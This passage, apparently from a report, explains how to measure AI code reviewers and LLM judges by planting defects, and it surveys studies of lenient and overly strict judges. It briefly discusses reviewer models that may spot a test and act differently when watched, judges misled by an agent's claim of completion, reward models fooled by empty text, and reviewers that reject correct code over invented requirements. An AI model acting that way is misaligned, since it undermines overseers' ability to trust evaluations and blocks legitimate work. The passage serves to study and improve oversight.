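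These averages show how many errors the referees noticed. The catch rate is the share of referees who recommended rejecting the paper, and one serious error can be enough for a referee to do that. Over 60% of the referees who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. But every test paper was defective, so the trial could not measure a false rejection rate. Some of the referees who rejected all three papers might have rejected sound ones too.

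### A procedure for an AI reviewer

Suppose a team wants to test the model that reviews its payment code. The tester draws defects at random from the team's records of incidents, reverted changes and late bug reports. One of these defects made customers pay twice. The code gave each payment a key so that the bank could ignore repeats, but it created a new key whenever it retried after a time-out. The tester puts the same mistake into a recent pull request that changes how retries work.

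Next, the tester confirms that the defect is real. In a short automated test that simulates a time-out, the altered code charges the customer twice, while the original charges once. The reviewer must also be able to detect the defect from the material it can read. If the only evidence is in a bank's manual the reviewer can't open, a miss doesn't reflect its judgement. An engineer should be able to explain why the code is wrong using only the material available to the reviewer. Requiring the engineer to find the fault unaided would be too strict, because only easy defects would remain in the test.

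The original pull request, which creates the key once, serves as the sound copy. It should match the defective copy in every other respect, so that a reviewer that objects to long functions, for example, will object to both. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, built 114 such pairs from hardware designs and showed the reviewer one member of a pair at a time. This matters in a live repository too, where a reviewer that can see both pull requests could find the defect by comparing them.

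It is best to plant one defect per pull request, because the reviewer's verdict applies to the whole pull request. Longer work can hold a few. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 12 errors in most of their research papers, but split them across three copies of each paper, four per copy, because a paper full of errors would be unusual. They kept a fourth copy without planted errors.

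The tester then grades each defect's severity, as Zubeldia and colleagues did, before seeing any verdicts. For example, charging a customer twice is critical, while a misleading log message is minor. Without grades, a catch rate of 60% could come from a reviewer that stops every critical defect or one that stops mainly trivial ones. Grades also keep the test fair to a reviewer that the team has told to reject only serious defects.

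The pull request goes to the reviewer by the normal route, with the usual prompt, tools and merge settings. Its description, branch name and history should look ordinary, and no comment or file name should reveal the defect. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists with similarly disguised cases. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's screening queue under invented names and dates of birth. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

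Evans and colleagues also kept the planted cases out of the official records, and they told a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report that the case was planted. Code needs stronger safeguards, because a planted bug that gets merged is a real bug. The safest place to run the test is a copy of the repository that never feeds a release. The copy should have the same merge rules as the original, so that the tester can see whether a rejection stops the merge. If the test must run in the live repository, an independent block must prevent the merge whatever the reviewer decides, and someone outside the review should keep a list of planted items and check afterwards that none reached the main version. For a monitor that approves an agent's commands, the planted command should run only in an isolated environment.

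Finally, someone reads the reviewer's reasons, because a rejection based only on a variable's name doesn't count as catching the double payment. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies to judge whether each review had found the planted error, and the three agreed immediately in 93.5% of cases.

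The tester should still record every rejection of a defective item, credited or not, because both rates used to calculate discrimination have to count rejections the same way. If only credited rejections counted for the defective copies, a reviewer that rejected 15% of items at random would score about −15 points, although its true discrimination is zero.

### How many defects to plant

A reviewer that rejects 12 of 20 planted defects has a measured catch rate of 60%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval, the kind Mahmud uses, runs from 36% to 81%. This result shows that the reviewer doesn't approve everything, but it leaves open whether it catches most defects or just over a third of them.

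Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many defects, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 48 catches out of 80, the interval runs from 48% to 71%, which is 22 points wide instead of 45. A tester comparing two reviewers needs about 150 defects for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 75% at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both reviewers the same defects usually reduces that number.

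Running the same 20 defects five times each doesn't produce 100 independent results, because repeated verdicts usually agree. When Mahmud took five verdicts per module from three models, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. Testing 100 versions of the double-payment bug has the same problem.

The test also needs enough sound copies to estimate the false rejection rate precisely. If the reviewer rejects 1 of 20 sound items, the estimated rate is 5%, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 25%. The tester can narrow this interval by adding ordinary pull requests that people have carefully checked. If the reviewer rejects 10 of 200 sound items, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval is 2.4% to 9%.

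The matched pairs can also show whether the reviewer's verdicts distinguish defective copies from sound ones. Suppose that in 20 pairs the reviewer rejects only the defective copy ten times, only the sound copy once, both copies twice and neither seven times. The nine pairs with matching verdicts don't help answer the question. In the other 11, a reviewer that couldn't tell the copies apart would be equally likely to reject either one, and would have only about a 1 in 170 chance of rejecting the defective copy at least ten times.

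### Ways the test can mislead

Even a narrow interval applies only to the kind of defect that the tester planted. The Air Force document acknowledged that some errors are easy for anyone to find while others are consistently hard to find, and artificial errors may well be the easy ones. On the same hardware designs, Mahmud's models missed real bugs about three times as often as they missed mutants. Zubeldia and colleagues admit that their planted errors may not match the natural mix.

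A tester also tends to plant the faults that come to mind, and a reviewer may be good at catching those. Suppose it catches 80% of coding slips and 10% of misunderstood requirements. If slips make up four fifths of the planted defects but only half of the naturally occurring defects, the measured catch rate is 66% and the real one is 45%. Reporting each type separately lets the team recalculate when it learns more about the mix of defects in its own work. Planting defects drawn at random from past incidents also helps, although it leaves out any kind of defect that nobody has noticed yet.

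Wrong labels distort both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If two of 20 planted defects turn out to be harmless and the reviewer rightly approved them, then 12 catches make a catch rate of 67%, not 60%. Mahmud traced half of the apparent misses in the original set to six "buggy" modules that worked correctly. Copies labelled sound can also contain real defects, and counting correct complaints about them as false alarms inflates the false-alarm rate. Zubeldia and colleagues used real preprints as their clean papers, so they checked whether each complaint about a clean copy was justified before calling it a false alarm.

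The reviewer may also recognise the test. This seems to have mattered little for human reviewers in the manuscript studies. One of Godlee et al.'s five groups didn't know it was in a study, and the groups' performance did not differ significantly. A language model might respond differently. A planted pull request can contain clues, such as an author with no history, an old date, or a fault unrelated to the change's stated purpose. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a reviewer examines such items more carefully than ordinary ones, its measured catch rate will be too high.

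The tester can check for this with the sound copies, which have the same invented history as the defective ones but no fault. The tester mixes them with ordinary pull requests and asks a separate copy of the model to pick out the test items. If it does better than chance, something other than the defect is making the test items recognizable. It is also worth searching the reviewer's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none doesn't prove that the reviewer was unaware. Altering a colleague's genuine pull request just before review, with the colleague's agreement, leaves fewer clues than inventing one.

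### When defects are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the effect is a form of leniency: people demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change significantly. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

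In the mammogram study, radiologists caught 70% of the planted cancers in the clinic, where planted and genuine cancers together made up about 1% of cases. Six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, and they caught 88%. False alarms were also more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although that difference was not statistically significant. The settings differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. A test in which half the cases contain defects may therefore overstate how well a person does at work.

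The same may not happen to a language model that judges each item in a fresh context. People's thresholds move with experience, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A model that starts each review with only its instructions and the item has no record of the other items, so its verdict can't depend on how many of them were defective. For such a model, a test with 50% defects should give the same catch rate as one with 1%, as long as the items are equally hard. The tester then doesn't have to mix 80 defects into thousands of sound items, as they would when testing people.

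The rarity of defects can still affect the model in other ways. Its instructions may mention that most submissions are fine. It may review many items in one long session or keep notes from earlier ones. Or a company may have trained it on past verdicts that were nearly all approvals, with a correction after each answer much like the feedback in the experiments. Such training would make the model lenient before the test began, and planted defects would reveal the leniency whatever their share of the test items. With a long session or saved notes, however, that share could change the result. The tester can check by submitting the same defects in a fresh session and again after 50 sound items. The reviewer could even become stricter, since Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people who received no feedback began to apply a rare category more widely.

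When a reviewer remembers earlier items, planting defects can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls in displays, 10% of which contained a T. The students got better at finding these rare Ts when the researchers added displays that always contained a T and showed them where it was after they answered. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, and it seemed to arise because targets felt less rare. An airport might welcome this improvement in its screeners, but a screener's score under regular planting may not hold once the planting stops.

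### Replaying old defects and waiting for new ones

A team can also replay past defects by restoring the code as it was before a known bug was found and running the current reviewer on it. The corrected version serves as the sound copy. Replays take little effort and use real defects, and the defective code can't ship. They work well for comparing a new model with the old one, because both can review the same cases in an afternoon. A replay can show whether a rejection blocks a merge only if it runs through a working copy of the merge system.

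The fix for an old bug may be available to the reviewer in its training data, the repository's later history or a linked bug report. Zubeldia and colleagues kept answers out of the training data by choosing papers that appeared after every tested model's training cutoff. A team can likewise prefer recent bugs and remove everything dated after the defective change.

A set of old cases should include bugs that the reviewer stopped and bugs from before the team adopted it, as well as bugs it missed. Many recorded incidents are defects that the current reviewer approved, and it will probably approve most of them again. A reviewer that catches 60% of all defects could score close to zero on a set made up only of its own misses. Evans and colleagues mixed their cases in this way, using some cancers that radiologists had found at the original screening and others that were visible only in hindsight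 on mammograms first read as normal.

Waiting for natural failures requires no artificial cases, but it is slow, and the team learns of a missed defect only after it causes a real failure. It can also overstate the catch rate, because some misses go unnoticed. Suppose 20 of a team's 1,000 monthly pull requests are defective and the reviewer catches 12. If half of the eight missed defects cause visible trouble within a few months, the team will know of only four misses. Even if it has checked every rejection and confirmed the 12 catches, it will calculate a catch rate of 12 out of 16, or 75%, when the true rate is 60%.

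## Experiments on leniency in language-model judges

The low catch rates that Ahmed, Sahai and Leong reported come from an experiment on programming homework. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Six language models wrote comments on how to fix the programs, and people labelled every comment as valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it contained a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Labels for GPT-4's comments already existed, and labelling the other five models' comments took about 200 hours. Of the 5,973 comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

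Fourteen models then judged the comments: the six that had written them and eight others, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge had the assignment, the student's program, its test results and a corrected version. The prompt included a warning that comments might be invalid and an instruction to analyze each one before giving a verdict.

Most judges approved over 96% of the valid comments, so their false rejection rates were below 4%. Their catch rates were typically below 25%. A judge with a catch rate of 25% and a false rejection rate of 4% would have a discrimination, the difference between the two, of 21 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, and also the highest false rejection rate, 16.2%, so its discrimination was 37 points.

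Because so few comments were invalid, accuracy did not reveal the problem. A judge that marked every comment valid would be right 92.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge at both limits (90.6%). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than twice as many invalid comments as the judge at both limits, but would be right only 81.5% of the time.

### Votes, vetoes and a correction

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of a model's comments were valid without having people label them all. The worst estimate from any single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After the researchers recovered most of those verdicts, the error fell to 4.8 points.

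A majority vote among lenient judges is still lenient, so the researchers also tried a "minority veto", which treats a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points. They used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a team would need its own labelled examples to set one.

The veto is less impressive at stopping bad comments. It caught 30.9% of them, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones, a discrimination of 26 points from 14 judges. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge, so no voting rule could have caught them. Letting any single judge veto a comment would catch the rest, but it could also reject up to 42% of the valid comments, because only 58% were approved by all 14.

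The other remedy was a regression. All 14 models wrote comments and judged one another's, which gives a 14-by-14 grid of approval rates. As in the Rogan-Gladen correction, each rate depends on the quality of the author's comments and the judge's two error rates. The grid has 196 observed rates and 42 unknowns. The regression searches for the values that best reproduce the grid, penalizing values that stray from those known from human labels. The penalty is heaviest for the catch rates. To assess a new model, a team collects the judges' verdicts on its comments, adds them to the grid as another row and reruns the regression.

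Without any human labels, the regression had an error of 15.8 points. With labels for one author model, it matched the best veto, and with labels for five, its average error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. But the six models were already similar, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their comments valid. Guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whoever wrote the comments, which Fiedler's results on exam questions call into doubt. It corrects only the overall estimate, so invalid comments still get through.

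### A lenient threshold or a missing ability

A judge may approve a faulty comment because it requires too much evidence to reject anything, or because it can't detect the fault. Lowering the evidence threshold helps only in the first case.

Suppose a judge gives each comment a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. Suppose the scores of valid and invalid comments follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.08 standard deviations apart. A threshold that rejects 4% of valid comments then catches 25% of invalid ones. A lower threshold that rejects 16.2% of valid comments catches about 54% of invalid ones, which almost exactly matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures. Gemini may therefore be no better at recognising bad feedback than the judge on both limits, and may only have a lower threshold for rejection.

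A year earlier, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) measured leniency differently in *Judging the Judges*. Their judges were given the correct answers to 400 trivia questions and marked nine models' answers against them. People agreed on 98.5% of these verdicts, so the task itself was not hard. The researchers assumed that a judge either knows the right verdict or guesses, and they defined leniency as the share of guesses in which the judge marks the answer "correct". Leniency was 69% for GPT-4 Turbo and 99% for Llama 2 70B.

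Under this assumption, the share of verdicts that a judge gets right without guessing equals its discrimination, because guesses reject good and bad answers equally often. That share was about the same for Llama 2 70B (66%) and JudgeLM-7B (68%), a model built for judging. But when guessing, Llama 2 almost always approved, while JudgeLM approved only 19% of the time. Llama 2 would thus catch 66% of wrong answers and reject 0.3% of right ones, while JudgeLM would catch 94% and reject 26%.

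The two assumptions lead to different conclusions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. If judges guess when they can't tell sound work from defective work, its higher discrimination means that it could tell them apart more often. If judges apply a threshold to a graded suspicion, the difference could come from its threshold alone. A single pair of rates can't settle the question, but a tester can ask for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict, then adjust the pass marks until a lenient judge and a strict one reject the same share of sound work. If the lenient judge then catches as many defects as the strict one, only its threshold was wrong. If it catches fewer, it is worse at detecting them.

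A judge can also catch some types of fault more often than others. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the trivia answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer.

### Proofs, rewards and agent transcripts

Later experiments have found leniency on harder tasks, though not in every judge. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. Of the seven models that graded the same proofs, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, with 72.2%. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones, so its pass rate was close to the experts' partly because the two kinds of error offset each other.

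Researchers at RAND built software that tests judges by altering the items they review. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, used it on transcripts of AI agents responding to harmful requests. They edited 16 to violate a scoring rubric and 16 to satisfy it, then asked four models to tell which was which. The next table converts both studies' results. The false rejection rates for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro on proofs follow from their pass rates.

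| Judge | Material | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Proofs | 25% | 2% | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Proofs | 60% | 12% | 48 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Proofs | 62% | 9% | 53 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent transcripts | 69% | 6% | 62.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent transcripts | 87.5% | 25% | 62.5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Agent transcripts | 87.5% | 6% | 81 points |

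On the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discriminated equally well, but Claude was more lenient. With only 16 transcripts of each kind, the difference may be due to chance. The 95% interval for the catch rate is 41% to 89% for Claude and 62% to 98% for Gemini.

Llama 4 Maverick was by far the most lenient judge of proofs, but it tied with GPT-4o as the best judge of transcripts. A reviewer's leniency on one task therefore poorly predicts its leniency on another. Much of Maverick's trouble with proofs could come from its threshold for rejecting them. If the bell-curve assumption holds, making it as strict as DeepSeek-V3 would raise its catch rate from 25% to about 56%, close to DeepSeek's 60%.

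Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, ran a much larger test of 27 judges, using 1,019 recordings of agents operating computers and phones. People labelled 57% of the runs as failures. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent had announced that the task was complete. On the 284 hardest recordings, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%.

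Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many reward models, whose judgments are used to train other models, accepted empty or generic text as correct. Retraining with negative examples almost eliminated the problem.

Some judges, like some code reviewers, are too harsh. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), both decision models and LLMs gave lower marks than human raters, possibly because they rarely awarded the top levels. Newer models also differ widely in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale. Their accuracy varied only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but on one group of items the leniency rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

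### Possible causes

Language-model judges may be lenient because their training rewards agreement. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings, and people may prefer agreeable answers. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Jain and colleagues measured what they call "agreeableness bias", but not its origin. In Thakur and colleagues' published estimates, JudgeLM-7B was the only one of eight judges that leaned towards rejection, which suggests that training can set a judge's threshold for approval. The result doesn't show that training on human approval made the others lenient, because all the language models used as judges had already been trained to follow instructions, leaving none without that training for comparison.

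Judges' preference for their own outputs explains little of the leniency in these experiments. Eight of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges had written none of the labelled comments, but each still missed at least 46% of the invalid ones. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how much judges favoured proofs by models from their own family, after adjusting for the quality of the proofs and each judge's general strictness. The effect ranged from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

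*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several other studies that did find such favouritism, and warns that simple comparisons can count a preference for better answers as favouritism. A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer only because it fails to detect the error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes separating this failure from self-preference by comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from an equally capable model. Only the excess counts as self-preference.

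**Errors shared between author and judge.** The evidence for shared errors is stronger. If 14 judges each caught 20% of the invalid comments independently, only about 4% would get past all of them, but Jain and colleagues found that over a quarter did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Some faults may be hard for any model to detect, but question difficulty explained little of this trend.

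Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. Adding more judges also has limits. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), mixed panels did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

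Polished writing seems to mislead judges of proofs especially. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. The researchers inspected the 20 cases where access to this material changed the grade most, and found that 80% were proofs that looked sophisticated but had fundamental logical errors. Sun and colleagues similarly found that judges relied more on an agent's account of what it had done than on the screenshots.

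A proof's appearance explains less of the judges' leniency. Gonzalez and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, favoured proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but only weakly, with correlations of about 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such preference and still passed 38% of the flawed proofs.

### What recalibration can fix

In an experiment on Olympiad proofs, training corrected a judge's average grade but not its grading ability. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions and had models grade the results from 0 to 7. They then trained a judge, Qwen3.5-27B, on solutions with planted errors and known grades. Before training, when it saw only the problem and the solution, the judge graded 3.4 points too low on average. After training, it graded 0.2 points too high.

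Even after training, the individual grades were nearly useless. Agreement, measured with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, rose only from −0.11 to 0.06. Chance would produce zero, and two human experts reached 0.76 on a similar set. Agreement was higher when the judge also had a reference solution and marking scheme. With these, training raised agreement from 0.36 to 0.47, and from 0.02 to 0.35 for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

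A single threshold may also not suit every kind of work. Gonzalez and colleagues' judges tended to overrate proofs in combinatorics and underrate those in complex analysis, where experts accept proofs that omit standard steps. Making a judge stricter overall would reduce the overrating but worsen the underrating.

Changing the prompt can shift a judge's threshold, but not reliably. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one cut the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little change in accuracy. But when Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised unproved use of advanced theorems, the model's agreement with the experts barely changed.

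Worked examples have mixed effects too. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) gave four examples to each of five judges of edited charts. Gemini 3 Pro's catch rate rose from 64% to 84% and GPT-5.2's from 70% to 83%, but the three weaker judges gained less than five points or got slightly worse. These figures don't include false rejections, so the two stronger judges may have become better at seeing faults or just stricter.

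Unbalanced examples in a prompt can make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a prompt with mostly accepted examples pushed a judge's approval rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while mostly rejected examples had no matching effect in the other direction. The worked example in Jain and colleagues' prompt contains only one verdict, "valid", which may have made their judges a little more lenient.

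Sometimes the judge lacks information it needs to see the fault. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that flagged a faulty answer only after the researchers also showed it three source passages. A stricter threshold might have made the judge reject that answer, but the judge would also have rejected sound answers that looked the same without the passages.

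## Experiments on reviewers of code

Unlike the lenient judges, language models that check short programs against a written requirement tend to be too strict. They stop nearly every bug, but many also reject a lot of correct code.

### Twelve reviewers of hardware code

For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud took 114 written specifications and paired each with two modules, which are small blocks of circuit description in the language Verilog. The correct module of each pair passes a simulation and the buggy one fails it. Code-writing language models had produced 97 of the bugs by accident, and engineers had put in the other 17 by hand. Twelve models judged all 228 modules without running them. Six of the results, converted to catch rates, look like this:

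| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 95 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 94 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 87 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 68 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 39 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 32 points |

Of the twelve models, all but Llama missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. False rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59% and account for most of the difference between good and bad reviewers.

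GPT-4.1 caught 112 of the 114 bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 110, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules, while Haiku rejected two. If the test had included only buggy modules, GPT-4.1 would have scored higher. If 10% of a team's modules were defective, about 86% of Haiku's rejections would be right, compared with 16% of GPT-4.1's.

Mahmud read through the false rejections and found that some reviewers had misapplied the rules of Verilog. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, claimed that an operation would cut a number off at four bits, but Verilog extends it to eight. Others invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to constructs that are legal in SystemVerilog, Verilog's successor. All twelve models rejected one supposedly correct module with good reason, because it contradicts a table in its own specification.

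Artificial bugs would have made the low miss rates look even lower. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a mutant, a copy of the correct module with an artificial bug. Across the twelve models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected correct versions about equally often in both tests. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to spot, whereas a language model's mistake sits in code that was generated to look right, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

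### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer that rejects most of what it sees will catch most bugs whether or not it understands them. Mahmud therefore had two models from different companies read the reasons given for all 1,309 correct rejections. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the 50 reasons the models had labelled false and agreed that 48 of them were false.

Overall, 94% of the correct rejections named the real fault. Haiku named it in all 110 of its catches and GPT-4.1 in 103 of its 112. If only catches that named the real fault count, Haiku's catch rate is 96% and GPT-4.1's is 90%, which reverses their order.

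One specification required the circuit to act only on a clock signal, but the buggy module could reset at any moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module because of a legal output declaration, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the declaration but overlooked the reset and approved the module. This was the only bug Gemini missed. The raw figures still count both rejections as catches.

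### Reasoning before the verdict

Under Mahmud's standard prompt, models gave a verdict followed by a short reason. Having them trace the circuit step by step and give the reason before the verdict cut GPT-4.1's false rejection rate from 59% to 19%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 54% to 18%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 39% to 16%. The rate changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

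A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can't change the verdict. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its reasoning. For example, Gemma approved a module, then worked out that it computed the wrong logical function and called it buggy. When the reason came first, the models got all 15 right.

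To find out which of the two changes mattered, Mahmud tested each separately on the three models that had improved most. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict made the answers three times as long and lowered accuracy by a point. Making both changes raised it by 13 points.

Part of that gain came from leniency, since GPT-4.1's misses rose from 2 bugs to 10 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 3 to 16. The bell-curve assumption about suspicion scores gives a rough estimate of how large that part was. If GPT-4.1 had only raised its threshold until it rejected 19% of the correct modules, its catch rate would have dropped to about 85%. It fell to 91%, so most of the change could be a shift in threshold. A higher threshold alone would have lowered Gemma's catch rate to about 86%, but it stayed at 96.5%, so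 Gemma seems to have become better at telling correct modules from buggy ones.

Taking a majority vote over five verdicts from the same model left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 points. GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong verdict all five times on 28 of the 228 modules, so voting could not correct those errors. Comparing verdicts from different models worked better. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules and were correct on 217 of those, which would leave nine for a team to settle by simulation.

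### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that requiring a reviewer to justify its verdict mostly made it harsher rather than more careful. They used three collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs, with a correct and a buggy program for each task. Five models judged the programs under three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a verdict, then an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no.

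With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o rejected all 164 buggy HumanEval programs, including the four it had accepted when asked only for a verdict. But it also rejected 120 correct programs, up from 43. As a result, discrimination (the percentage of buggy programs rejected minus the percentage of correct programs rejected) fell from 71 points to 27.

The models rarely rejected correct code over style or speed. In 48% of the false rejections that came with reasons, the stated reason was an error in the program's logic, often with no example of an input that would make the program fail. In another 14%, it was a requirement that the task didn't contain.

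Jin and Chen's remedy runs the original code and the proposed fix on the task's tests and on extra inputs that a model generates. It overturns the rejection if the two behave identically, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, with a small increase in missed bugs for most models. The remedy needs tests good enough to expose the bugs, which a reviewer of new code often doesn't have.

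The fullest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, the order that worked badly for Mahmud's weaker models. Jin and Chen did not try the reverse order, so their result shows only that asking for an explanation and a fix after the verdict makes reviewers harsher, not that reasoning does.

### Errors in the answer key

False rejection can only be measured on programs that are correct, and many of the programs labeled correct in this experiment weren't. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) checked the labels before repeating the experiment in November with six newer models from six companies.

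The MBPP checks never ran. Each test file defined them inside a function that nothing called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs came from only 91 different tasks, and a single mislabelled program could count against a reviewer several times. Many of the buggy programs would not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. At least 28 of the programs with indentation errors had no other known fault, so a reviewer that followed the prompt and approved one would have been marked as missing a bug.

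Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed this audit and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, which resulted in 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. A search for inputs that would break the programs labeled correct then found defects in 79 of them. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7.

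Each pair of numbers in the next table compares results from the verdict-only prompt with those from the fullest prompt. The top row uses Farrag's averages of Jin and Chen's figures.

| Reviewers and labels | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% → 60.7% | 47 → 31 points |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% → 20.3% | 78 → 74 points |
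| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% → 16.0% | 88 → 83 points |
| Farrag's six models, corrected labels | 3.7% → 5.9% | 95 → 93 points |

The fullest prompt raised the false rejection rate in every row, and by a similar proportion in the first three. But the increase is only about two points on the corrected labels. Many of the "false" rejections had been right. One round of checking confirmed that 39 programs were defective, and for 29 of them, a reviewer that rejected the program had named the defect.

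The corrected rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that some reviewer had rejected, so faulty programs that every reviewer approved may still count as correct. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for example through integer overflow, count as correct, the false rejection rate rises from 5.0% to 8.7%.

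With the original labels and scoring, Farrag's models still rejected only about a third as many correct programs as Jin and Chen's did, so bad labels don't explain why Jin and Chen's reviewers were so much harsher. Farrag's models were newer, but the sampling settings and system prompts had also changed, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Ability seems to be one factor. When two models from the same release were compared on the audited labels under the fullest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

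### One hundred submissions

Farrag worked out what the corrected rates would mean for a team that submits 100 programs, 10 of them buggy. With the verdict-only prompt, the reviewer rejects 9.9 of the buggy programs and 3.3 of the correct ones on average, so a quarter of its rejections are wrong. With the fullest prompt, it also rejects 9.9 buggy programs on average but 5.3 correct ones, so just over a third of its rejections are wrong.

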